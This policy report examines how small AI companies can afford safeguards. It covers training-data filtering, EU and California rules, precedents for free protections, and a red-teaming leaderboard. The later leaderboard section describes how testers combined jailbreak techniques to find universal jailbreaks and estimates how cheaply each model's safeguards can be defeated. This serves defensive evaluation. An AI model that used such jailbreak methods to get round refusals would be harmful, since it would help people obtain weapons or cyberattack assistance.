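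Cleaning the list did not fix existing copies of it or the models already trained on it. LAION urged everyone who still held the old dataset to switch to the new one, but could not make them. Thiel told Fortune (2023) that legitimate sites could stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion, particularly those that people often used to make abusive images. The company Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face, but only around the time the clean dataset came out, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). Anyone who had already downloaded that version could keep using it.

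Dangerous biology would be harder to filter out than abuse images. Those images are illegal, and expert charities already held 16 million fingerprints of them. Nobody has such a list for virology papers, most of which are legal and useful.

### Would a clean copy help attackers?

Labels would also show attackers which documents to collect for fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues kept the documents they had removed private as a precaution.

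Publishing only the clean copy still reveals what was removed, because anyone can compare it with the original. LAION addressed this by removing about 65 million harmless or merely unsuitable entries along with the 2,236 links to suspected abuse material, so only about one removal in 29,000 pointed to such material. That won't work for biology, because about one in nine of the documents that the strictest *Deep Ignorance* filter removed was probably dangerous. Even removing half the corpus would only lower that share to one in 53.

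For the most dangerous subjects, it would be better to give the labels only to developers whose identity and purpose someone has checked. A developer could still leak them, and a trained virologist could find many of the papers anyway, but this would keep a ready-made collection away from people who couldn't assemble one.

### Who decides what is dangerous?

With a shared corpus, one group's decisions about what to remove would affect many models. For example, when Google made C4, a widely used cleaned version of Common Crawl, it removed pages that contained words from a crowdsourced list of obscenities. Baack recounts that this also deleted harmless pages from LGBTQIA+ communities.

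Modern data labelling depends heavily on large companies' models. Idahl and colleagues wrote an 8,000-word rulebook, had several leading models apply it to sample documents, and trained their own models on the answers. They measured accuracy by how often the results agreed with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Some companies' safety filters blocked the worst documents, so people had to label a few by hand. A nonprofit that built a danger filter this way would inherit the big developers' judgement and might get no labels for the pages where it most needed them.

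O'Brien and colleagues avoided deciding which virology to filter by using an existing test as their target. Özcan and colleagues want subject experts inside the bodies that evaluate AI risks, and point to the scientific advisory board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. A similar board could decide what to filter and hear appeals from scientists whose work the filter removes.

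### Would science suffer, and would anyone use it?

Deleting pages would hurt science more than labelling them, because a label that one developer uses to leave out medical papers can help another find them. Common Crawl already distributes optional quality and category labels made with free classifiers from IBM. Common Crawl's *GneissWeb Annotations Examples* (2026) shows users how to select sites that probably contain scientific medical material. Rathi and Radford similarly suggest offering two versions of closed models, a filtered one for the public and a full one for trusted users.

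Developers may also ignore a clean copy because they expect filtering to make their models worse. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that, given enough training, a model with 1 billion parameters did best on the unfiltered crawl. Larger models trained on unfiltered data overtook their filtered counterparts sooner. The filters selected pages for quality rather than safety, and the strictest kept only about a tenth of the pages it sorted. Removing 1% of the data for safety should do much less damage, but the finding still gives developers with plenty of computing power a reason to distrust anybody's cleaned data.

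Small developers have the opposite incentive, because good data reduces the computing they need. Idahl and colleagues cite a filtered dataset, FineWeb-Edu, that matched the next-best open dataset on a general knowledge test with about an eighth of the training text. A startup might well choose a good, safe corpus to save money. Startups would therefore adopt a voluntary clean copy fairly readily, but large developers would hardly use it, so it can't replace a duty on them.

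### Grants, levies, pools and gifts

Filtering would cost little by the standards of AI. Adding a new subject would cost $280,000, less than 1% of what Britain's Alignment Project has raised. Computing for upkeep would cost about $3,300 per billion new pages. Most of the money would go to the experts who keep the definitions current, and a fund of $1 million a year could probably cover several subjects.

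A government could pay for the filtering. An article in Lawfare argues for a public bank of training data, so that new companies wouldn't have to scrape the web themselves at great expense and legal risk. The proposal is meant to promote competition, but a government that built such a bank could also filter the data before sharing it with startups. This risks political censorship, so the expert board should be independent of whoever funds it.

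A levy would follow Pigou more closely by charging the companies whose products create the risk. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes that a public trust collect web data and license it to commercial developers for a percentage of their revenue. A levy of 0.002% on companies with combined revenue of $50 billion would raise $1 million, and a startup with $500,000 in revenue would owe $10. The levy should apply to revenue rather than to use of the shared data, so that a company with its own crawler could not avoid it. It would still raise little from developers that give their models away.

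Pooled donations are the quickest to arrange. ROOST raised $27 million this way, and LAION wants a common initiative to supply fingerprints of illegal images to everyone who builds datasets. *Deep Ignorance* depended on chips that the cloud company CoreWeave donated for developing its filters. But donors can stop whenever they like, and each has reason to hope the others will keep giving. Özcan and colleagues ask public and philanthropic funders to support research on safeguards, but such funding suits one-off projects better than a filter that needs decades of maintenance.

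Large companies also give things away, and the terms of a gift matter more than its size. OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers $1 billion in credits to people who defend computer systems. The credits are useful, but they pay for OpenAI's service, so a defender who builds on it will have to start paying or rebuild when the credits run out. IBM published the tools behind Common Crawl's labels for anyone to download, so users can keep them whatever IBM does next. Small developers should prefer tools they can keep, and large companies that want to help with filtering should give away classifiers and labelled examples rather than credits.

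*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* warns that shared responsibility must not make leading developers less accountable, which is a good reason to divide the cost. Developers of powerful base models should pay to filter their own data, because they can do it most cheaply and they chose to build the model. A levy on the largest companies should pay for the definitions, expert examples and restricted labels that everyone can share. If levies take too long to arrange, a government grant could cover the first few years. A startup that pretrains a risky model would get these shared resources free and pay only to run the filter, while the homework company would pay nothing.

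## Should the law exempt small companies, help them or treat them like large ones?

Levies and grants change who pays for a safeguard, but legislatures also decide which companies must have one. California's SB 53 exempts nearly all small companies, the European Union's AI Act helps them comply, and a new EU ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material applies to companies of every size.

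### Help: the EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The main areas listed in Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) include recruitment, credit, education and products such as medical devices. A chatbot that only explains algebra probably isn't high-risk, but it probably would be if it also marked pupils' work, because the education category includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes. The homework company would then have to document its system, manage its risks, arrange for human oversight and run a quality management system (written procedures for designing, testing and correcting the product).

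The original Act made some of this easier for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), roughly companies with fewer than 250 staff and at most €50 million in annual turnover. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and extended much of the help to small mid-caps, companies too large to be SMEs but with fewer than 750 staff. The European Commission's *Article 62* and *Article 58* give the original terms for fees and sandboxes (supervised test schemes), and the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the changes.

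| Measure | What an SME gets | What the Omnibus changed |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory sandboxes | Free and priority access, with an answer within three months | Gave countries until August 2027 to open one |
| Technical documents | A simplified form that assessors must accept | Added small mid-caps |
| Quality management | Permission to simplify some parts | Extended this from the very smallest firms to all SMEs without partner or linked companies |
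| Assessment fees | Lower fees, in proportion to size | Nothing |
| Fines | A lower maximum | Added small mid-caps, but not for prohibited practices |

The lower maximum fine could matter more to a startup than the simpler forms. A large company that breaks one of the Act's prohibitions risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For an SME, the maximum is the lower of the two, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99*. A startup with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €140,000.

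Growing companies still face a sudden jump in the maximum fine for a prohibited practice. An SME with a turnover of €50 million risks at most €3.5 million, while a small mid-cap with €60 million risks up to €35 million. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, argues for a smooth transition as companies grow, but lawmakers evidently didn't want to extend that to the worst practices.

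The biggest change was a delay, which helps companies of every size. The high-risk duties for areas such as recruitment and education were due to start on 2 August 2026 and now start on 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products such as medical devices now start on 2 August 2028. The EU delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive.

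The duties don't apply to a system already on the market when they start, unless its design later changes significantly. A startup that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore avoid rules that bind a rival launching a month later. But startups often redesign their products, so the advantage may not last.

Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). In *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, Stan (2026) reports that industry finds the EU's wider deregulation drive too slow, while digital-rights groups say it goes too far.

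### What a startup gets in a regulatory sandbox

In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops and tests a product under a regulator's supervision for a limited time. (This is different from the software sandboxes that isolate an agent and from Singapore's testing sandbox.) The company and the regulator agree on a plan, which may include tests with real users. The company gets advice on what the law requires and, at the end, a report it can show to assessors. If the company follows the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith, the regulator can't fine it for breaking the AI Act during the tests, but the company remains liable for any damage it causes.

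The report doesn't replace certification. Computertrends' *Ovlivněte podobu regulatorního AI sandboxu v Česku*, an article about the planned Czech sandbox, explains that a participant remains responsible for obeying the law and that the regulator can't act as its lawyer. Processing personal data in a sandbox also must not lead to decisions affecting the people concerned, a condition that WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) singles out as particularly challenging. Under that condition, a hiring startup could test its software on old applications but couldn't reject anyone based on the results.

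Whether a startup can currently join a sandbox depends on where it is. Spain started early and chose 12 projects for a trial sandbox in 2025. The Czech standards agency is still surveying companies about what they want from a sandbox and whether they would join a first pilot group. Outside the EU, Dubai's AI Sandbox is taking applications until 18 December 2026 from local and foreign companies that have at least a basic working product. According to WAM's *Dubai Future Foundation launches AI Sandbox* (2026), participants get technical, policy and commercial expertise, regulatory guidance and possibly exemptions from some rules.

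EU countries have until 2 August 2027 to open their sandboxes. A startup that applied that day might not get an answer until 2 November, a month before the first high-risk duties begin. It would have almost no time to test its system and fix any problems.

The Omnibus also allows the EU's AI Office to open an EU-wide sandbox, which the European Commission had planned for 2028. Small firms would get priority, but the sandbox would cover only systems built on their provider's own general-purpose model and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. The homework company uses someone else's model, so it wouldn't qualify.

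On 4 December 2026, EU governments agreed on a recommendation setting out common principles for regulatory sandboxes of all kinds, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The principles include keeping paperwork low for both companies and authorities. The recommendation isn't binding, but Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the Commission's proposal for it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

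### What would compliance cost a small firm?

The best-known cost estimates date from 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal, and the highest is at least 27 times the lowest. The European Commission published one in its impact assessment. Renda and colleagues (2021) supplied many of the underlying figures in a study for the Commission led by the think tank CEPS. Mueller (2021) used those figures in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, a critical report for the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank.

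| Estimate | Cost to the firm | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | €9,000 to €14,500 per system, including outside checks | The system is worth about €170,000, and the firm already does some of the work |
| Renda and colleagues | About €29,000 per system, plus €193,000 to €330,000 to set up quality management and €71,400 a year to run it | The firm does none of the work yet |
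| Mueller | Up to €400,000 | The firm has a turnover of €10 million and no quality management system |

Most of the difference comes from the quality management system. Its highest set-up cost plus one year of running costs is €401,400, almost exactly Mueller's figure. A medical device maker probably has such a system already, while a startup selling hiring software probably doesn't. CEPS researchers objected that Mueller had presented an extreme case as typical, since only high-risk systems need quality management and some firms already have it.

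The estimates also differ in whether they include human oversight. Renda and colleagues include nearly €8,000 for it in their €29,000 estimate, while the Commission counts it as a separate cost to the customer using the system.

For Mueller's firm, €400,000 is 4% of turnover, or 40% of profit if its profit margin is 10%. For a startup with a turnover of €1 million, it would be 40% of turnover. The startup shouldn't need to spend that much, because ten people don't need the procedures of a company with two hundred, and under the Act quality management should be proportionate to a provider's size. But it still has to write the procedures, and part of that cost is fixed.

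The Omnibus lets more firms simplify quality management, which is the right cost to reduce. The savings depend on guidelines the Commission has to write, and the simpler version must still give the same level of protection. The estimates probably overstate the cost for a small firm that makes full use of the new rules, though nobody can say by how much. A firm whose homework chatbot isn't high-risk avoids nearly all of this cost.

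### Exemption: California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Some duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue (Mayer Brown, 2025).

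| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Hasn't trained a model above the computing threshold | None |
| Above the threshold, with revenue of $500 million or less | Publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents |
| Above the threshold, with higher revenue | Also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks |

The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), as published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

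Very few startups come near the computing threshold. A *Deep Ignorance* model with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens, took about

6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations.

SB 53's threshold is about 4,400 times higher, and reaching it would cost around $277 million at the same price per operation. The law therefore exempts the homework company and almost every other startup, regardless of revenue.

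Under the revenue test, a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell yet counts as small, even if its model is among the strongest in the world. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a rich parent company from using a small subsidiary to avoid the rules, but it doesn't help when the money comes from independent investors.

Legislators added the revenue test late. According to a California Assembly analysis written when the threshold was $100 million, the test was meant "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The bill's supporters later raised the threshold to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits, both to address opposition, according to a later Assembly analysis.

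The thresholds may change again. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, considers it an open question which companies to cover. From 1 January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, reports that California also published recommendations for further legislation in November 2026, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers.

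### The dispute over SB 1047

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. It would have covered only models that passed the same computing threshold and cost more than $100 million to train, whatever the developer's revenue. Companies that modified such a model would have become responsible for it only if they spent more than $10 million and used a large amount of computing. Covered developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and hire an auditor every year.

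Startups and the bill's supporters disagreed about whether it would cost startups anything. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, argued that a startup spending less than these amounts had no duties under the bill. He was right about direct costs. But the startup investor Y Combinator warned in a letter, signed by more than a hundred founders, that the bill could "undermine competition". Opponents feared above all that developers such as Meta would stop releasing open-weight models if they could be liable for what other people did with them. A startup that depended on a free model would then have to pay for another one.

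Nobody could reliably estimate that indirect cost, because it depended on how a few large developers would react. Supporters thought the risk was worth taking. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who often warns about the dangers of AI, called the bill "a very sensible approach".

In his veto message for SB 1047, Newsom objected to the exemption for smaller models, writing, "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". A year later he signed SB 53, which also exempts smaller models and adds a revenue test. But SB 53 requires much less, so leaving some companies out distorts competition less.

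A federal agreement of September 2026 covers even fewer companies. Six have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The commitments are voluntary, and small developers haven't made them. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* contrasts the federal preference for self-regulation with the dozens of AI and privacy bills that California's legislature passed a month earlier.

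### Equal duties: abuse images and companion chatbots

Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned some systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Suppose a three-person startup adapts an open-weight image model so that customers can edit photos of people. To find out whether it may sell the product in the EU, it has to work through these questions:

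1. Is the product meant to make such material? If so, the startup can't sell it.
2. If not, could users foreseeably and repeatedly make it without significant technical changes? For software that edits clothing and bodies, the answer is probably yes.
3. Does the product have reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this, and does the startup correct misuse that it sees or hears about? If not, it can't sell the product.

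The preamble lists possible safeguards, including data cleaning, refusal training, filters and ways to report abuse. Which safeguards are reasonable depends on the system, not the company's size, so a startup with three employees can't use its size to defend a missing filter.

The penalty does depend on size, since the lower maximum for SMEs applies here too. With a turnover of €2 million, the startup risks a fine of up to €140,000 instead of €35 million. That is still a lot of money for a three-person company, and regulators can also take the product off the market.

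The same duties can be harder for a small firm to meet, even when the tools are free. For example, a startup without reviewers can't get OpenAI's free detector for new abuse material. Testing is also legally delicate, since the preamble accepts red teaming to check compliance with the ban on child abuse material only where national law provides a defence.

California's SB 1119, signed in September 2026, gives small and large companies the same duties for companion chatbots. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, the law applies to anyone who offers such a chatbot to users in the state, with exceptions for some educational and workplace products. Operators must either check users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. If they admit children, they must assess the risks before release, prepare for conversations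 about suicide and limit use to two hours a day unless a parent changes the setting. The law also requires independent child safety audits.

A company with seven staff, like Nomi, would have the same basic duties as Character.AI. If an audit cost $50,000, it would take 10% of revenue at a company that earns $500,000 and 0.01% at one that earns $500 million. Some small operators may leave California, as Chub AI left Australia.

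The same legislature treated other products differently. National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026) reports that one law requires only businesses with more than $500 million in revenue to identify their customer service chatbots as AI and offer a human on request. Another law, which requires hidden labels in AI-generated images, video and audio, used to cover only systems with more than a million monthly users, but legislators removed that threshold. Providers must also offer a free tool for checking the labels, though they may use a qualifying third party's tool. Many small companies could share one tool, which would reduce the cost of meeting the same requirements as large companies.

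### Which approach suits which harm?

The case for exemption is strongest when a duty has a high fixed cost and small companies cause little of the harm. A rule that makes a customer service chatbot connect people to a human within 15 minutes could require a five-person shop to hire someone. Exempting the shop would leave its customers with slightly less protection and convenience, but applying the rule to every company could push some small shops back to email.

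Exempting small companies works badly when one small product can do serious damage. A chatbot that encourages a child to harm themselves is just as dangerous if its maker has seven employees. Small companies that make companion chatbots also seem to have weaker safeguards than large ones, so an exemption would remove the duty from the companies whose safeguards it would improve most. California was right not to include an exemption in SB 1119.

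Biological models are the most worrying gap. AISI's largest protein model has 3 billion parameters, far too few to bring it near SB 53's threshold, and a model that handles only proteins may not count as general-purpose. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than SB 53's. Even that would cover a model of this size only if it had been trained on about 5.6 trillion tokens, ten times as many as *Deep Ignorance* used. A better test would be whether the model was trained on the proteins of dangerous viruses, regardless of its size or developer.

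Imposing the same duties on small and large companies harms competition, and large companies know it. A company that already has lawyers and auditors can accept a new reporting rule that would drive out a smaller rival. Legislators can limit this harm by requiring a result, such as adequate protection against abuse images, and letting startups achieve it with a shared filter. They should be more reluctant to impose the same paperwork on everyone, because paperwork is mostly a fixed cost and protects users only indirectly.

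Helping small companies avoids both problems in principle, because the company keeps its duties and the public pays part of the fixed cost. In practice, the EU set the duties first and then had to postpone them because the standards and authorities weren't ready. The delay saved small firms money, but it left people who apply for jobs or loans without the AI Act's main protections for another 16 months. Governments should have the forms, test schemes and guidance working before a duty starts, and they should fund enough staff to answer startups' questions within weeks.

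One law can also combine the three approaches. The homework company would have to protect pupils from sexual content and would get a free test and filter to help, but it would not have to publish a plan for catastrophic risks. A startup with a powerful virus model would need such a plan even if it had no revenue, and should get expert help to write it.

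## Do free safeguards get used, and do they stop attackers?

A free filter protects the homework company's pupils only if the company installs it and keeps it running. Nobody seems to publish good figures on how many small companies do this with AI safety tools. The available figures measure other things, so three older cases in which a protection became free are a better guide to what will happen.

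### What the usage figures count

Moonshot has 308 stars on GitHub, which show interest but don't establish that anyone uses it. Osprey's 50 million events a day do show use, but at companies like Bluesky. Kyodo's reviewers sent 19 reports of suspected child abuse material in under two weeks. That figure comes closest to a result, though it doesn't measure how many children were protected.

Download counts can overstate or understate how widely a safeguard is used. If a company's software downloads a guard model every night, it adds 365 downloads a year for a single product. A hosting service might download the same model once and use it for a thousand customers' chatbots. The counts also include downloads by attackers who want a private copy to practise on.

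Even a filter in daily use may prevent little harm. Suppose it blocks 10,000 messages a year and 9% of those blocks are correct, as in the earlier example. If the model provider's own filter would have stopped 700 of those 900 harmful messages anyway, the free filter prevented 200. Measuring this for real products would require comparing them with similar products that lack the filter, and none of these projects has published such a comparison. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds that there is also no agreed way to judge whether leading developers' safeguards are effective or how they compare.

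### Web certificates

A website needs a certificate before browsers will trust an encrypted (HTTPS) connection to it. Encryption stops someone on the same café wifi from reading or altering the page. In 2015, the five largest commercial sellers charged an average of $178 a year for a basic certificate, according to *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019). Installing one often took an administrator over an hour, and the certificate expired after about a year.

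Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service that opened to the public in December 2015, offers free certificates that a program on the web server requests, installs and renews automatically. StartCom, a certificate seller, had offered free certificates for non-commercial sites since 2011, but it charged for cancelling them. Aas and colleagues, several of whom founded Let's Encrypt, attribute its success to being both free and automatic.

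The encrypted share of page visits in Google Chrome then rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). ISRG (2025), the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt, gives lower worldwide figures based on Firefox, where the share rose from below 30% to about 80%. Both shares have barely changed since.

The number of certificates Let's Encrypt has issued overstates how many sites gained encryption from it. By January 2019 it had issued 538 million certificates, but only 91 million were still valid, because each lasts 90 days. Some of the certificates replaced ones that site owners had previously bought, which saved the owners money but did not give visitors encryption they had lacked. Among sites that stayed in the top million from 2015 to 2019 and ended up with Let's Encrypt, 75% had already used HTTPS with a certificate from another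 provider.

Let's Encrypt authenticated only 3.7% of new encrypted connections in a test version of Firefox in September 2019, because the busiest sites mostly used companies that sell certificates. Much of the growth in encrypted traffic therefore came from sites that could afford to pay. The free service mattered most to small sites, and most of the sites that adopted it were new to HTTPS. In *A Note from our Executive Director*, Aas (2025) says that Let's Encrypt can't claim all the credit.

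Web hosts and browsers helped spread HTTPS. Hosts such as Wix turned on free certificates for all their customers, so a bakery could have an encrypted website without its owner knowing what a certificate was. The largest hosts that did this accounted for 34% of the names on Let's Encrypt's certificates. Google announced that Chrome would eventually mark every unencrypted page "not secure". By the time it did so, nearly two years later, 83 of the 100 biggest sites used HTTPS by default, up from 37, according to Google's *A milestone for Chrome security*. The prospect of a public warning gave businesses a strong reason to switch, though they also had others.

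Not everyone used the tool, even though it was free and easy. Thompson and colleagues contacted companies responsible for the most unencrypted visits and found that for many, switching wasn't especially hard but "simply has not received attention". Google planned to have Chrome, starting in October 2026, ask users for permission before opening an unencrypted public site for the first time.

Widespread use of HTTPS also didn't end fraud on the web, because a certificate protects the connection to a site whether a bank or a criminal runs it. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, had HTTPS by 2019.

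### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories can order synthetic DNA from companies that build it to a customer's design. A customer could order pieces of a dangerous virus, so some companies compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences. If an order matches, they check whether the customer has a legitimate reason for it.

According to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a company that wanted to screen nucleic acid synthesis orders used to have to hire experts in fields such as molecular biology and computer science or keep paying for commercial software. At least three free programs now exist: the Common Mechanism, SecureDNA and SeqScreen Nano. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026) conclude in *Competitive Compliance* that free tools have significantly reduced the cost of screening.

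Software can't do all the work, though. In 2017, *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* reported that most of the cost of checking sequences came from ambiguous orders, which need a highly trained person's judgement. Checking customers also costs money. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites £0.95 per order for gene-length DNA, or £9,500 a year for a company with 10,000 such orders.

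The change in use is much less clear for gene synthesis screening than for certificates. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, have most of the world's capacity for making genes and promise to screen orders. But the consortium is older than the free tools, and nobody seems to have counted how many companies started screening because the software became free. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification* describes adoption as still limited in 2026, with cost as a major barrier.

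Competition explains part of this. A company that screens takes longer over some orders and can lose customers to a rival that doesn't, according to *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*. Free software removes the licence fee but not the delay. Voluntary guidance in Britain and self-certification in the United States encouraged more companies to screen, but practices remained very uneven. In 2023 no country required screening by law (*Safety by design*). Franz and colleagues want a legal duty to screen, partly so that careful companies stop losing business. They cite a UK analysis that puts the security benefit at about £3.50 for every £1 spent, though that figure must depend heavily on the assumed likelihood of an attack.

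The DNA industry has a shared test that AI companies could copy. Unlike a count of downloads, it measures what a company's screening catches. Since August 2025 the US standards agency NIST has supplied a monthly set of 1,000 sequences, of which 200 are dangerous, 200 are harmless and 600 don't count towards the score. A company marks each sequence "flag" or "no flag" and gets a score, and NIST receives the results without the company's name. A company that catches all 200 could still be missing about 1.5% of dangerous sequences, and the most careless companies may never ask for the test.

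### Matching known abuse images

Websites can use the same kind of fingerprint lists that LAION used to clean its dataset. The best-known program for this is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009. Its fingerprints still match after someone resizes a picture. Microsoft lets approved organisations use it free, and child protection charities share their lists.

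There is no sensible earlier price to compare with, because an ordinary company can't lawfully collect the images it would need to make its own list. Sharing the list made this protection both possible and cheap for small companies, though they still need someone to check matches and send reports.

NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for reports of suspected child exploitation, received about 1.1 million reports in 2014 and 36.2 million in 2023. This growth doesn't show that small companies adopted the tools, because most of the 2023 reports came from Meta's services and fewer than 250 companies sent any. The number fell to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because companies could now combine reports about the same incident, so the fall isn't good evidence of less abuse.

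American law requires companies to report apparent abuse material that they find, but not to search for it. Companies probably search anyway to protect their reputations, since no mainstream company wants such images on its servers. Matching only recognises images that are already on a list, so it misses new ones.

### Are AI filters more like certificates or DNA screening?

| | Web certificates | DNA screening | Known abuse images | AI filters |
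|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is free | The certificate and its installation | Software | Software and lists, for approved organisations | Guard models, tests, some checking services |
| What the company still has to decide | Almost nothing | Whether to fill unclear orders | Whether a match is correct | The rules, the thresholds and what to do about flags |
| Who notices if it is missing | Every visitor, through the browser | Hardly anyone | Hardly anyone | Hardly anyone |
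| Main pressure to adopt it | Browsers and web hosts | An industry group and government guidance | A duty to report, and reputation | A few new laws, and shops such as Amazon |

AI filters resemble DNA screening more than they resemble web encryption. Filters and DNA screening both need human judgement, and both can annoy honest customers and send them to a competitor. A browser warns people about an unencrypted page before they type a password, but a parent who tries the homework chatbot can't tell whether anything checks its answers. AI filter software is already free, so making it cheaper won't change much.

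The web hosts' success with certificates strengthens the case for hosting services to switch on a basic filter by default. App stores could also show whether a chatbot for children has passed a standard test, much as browsers show whether a site has a valid certificate. But a host can't know that the homework company wants to allow lessons on explosives, so a default filter would be cruder than a certificate and would need to be easy to adjust.

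### How much safeguards differ between providers

The best recent comparison of how well safeguards stop attackers is a public leaderboard that the research group FAR.AI launched in July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested how well hosted models refuse to help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and with cyberattacks.

They wrote 72 harmful requests for each of these five areas. They then generated 1,000 random combinations of common jailbreak techniques, and an experienced tester put together another 500. They first tried each combination on a few requests, then tested only the promising ones on the full set. They counted a combination as a "universal jailbreak" if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one area.

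| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among the expert's 500 | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The weakest model therefore cost at least 240 times less to defeat than the two strongest. For cyberattacks alone, the cost of defeating Grok fell to $24 (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026)). Protection also varied between models from the same company. Ten of the expert's combinations worked in biology on the earlier Grok 4.3 and none worked on Grok 4.5, but the newer model was no better in the other four areas.

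The dollar figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than as real prices. In a check against human reviewers, the automatic judge missed about 24% of successful attacks and counted 2% of failed ones as successful, so attacks probably succeeded more often than reported. The researchers also didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

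The two zeros don't prove that those models are secure, because finding nothing in 1,000 random tries is compatible with a success rate of up to 0.3%. The researchers drew from more than 100 million combinations, so as many as 300,000 could still work. They also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which work better against strong defences but cost more.

The leaderboard is free and useful to a startup choosing a model to build on. The tests used the same kind of API connection the startup would use, so they measure the protection it would inherit. The homework company should be more careful, because the leaderboard doesn't cover sexual content or self-harm. The results date from June and July 2026, and Google has since released a newer model.

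### What the Minimal Standard asks for

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard is deliberately low. A model meets it if no known or easily found version of the common jailbreaks it lists can reliably get usable help with the weapons or cyberattacks in the test. A model that fails lacks protection that competitors already have, but one that passes may still have other weaknesses.

The standard doesn't prescribe one design, but Timm and colleagues recommend five measures. A small company can manage some of them.

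| Recommended measure | Who can do it |
|---|---|
| Monitor the model's reasoning before it answers | Mostly the provider |
| Monitor the model's internal signals | Whoever runs the model and can read its activations |
| Put separate filters on inputs and outputs | Almost any company |
| Train the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's | Whoever trains or fine-tunes the model |
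| Test combinations of jailbreaks, not just single ones | Any company with suitable tools and some expertise |

FAR.AI argues that developers can meet the standard "simply" with publicly described methods. That seems optimistic for a small developer, because the strongest safeguards in the test took more than a year of repeated improvement. FAR.AI also shares its unredacted report only with governments, safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers. This precaution is sensible, but a startup would have to build its tests without the most useful details.

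*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI products. A small company could then meet part of the requirement by building on a model that had already passed, but it would still have to test its own changes.

### When a refused user can go elsewhere

Strong safeguards at one company achieve less when an attacker can use another company's model. In a simple model where the attempts are independent,

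chance of getting help somewhere = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where each p is the chance that one service gives in. Suppose that an attacker tries five services. Four give in 1% of the time and the fifth 50% of the time.

| Change | Chance of getting help somewhere |
|---|---|
| None | 52% |
| The four strong services improve from 1% to 0.1% | 50% |
| The weak service improves from 50% to 10% | 14% |

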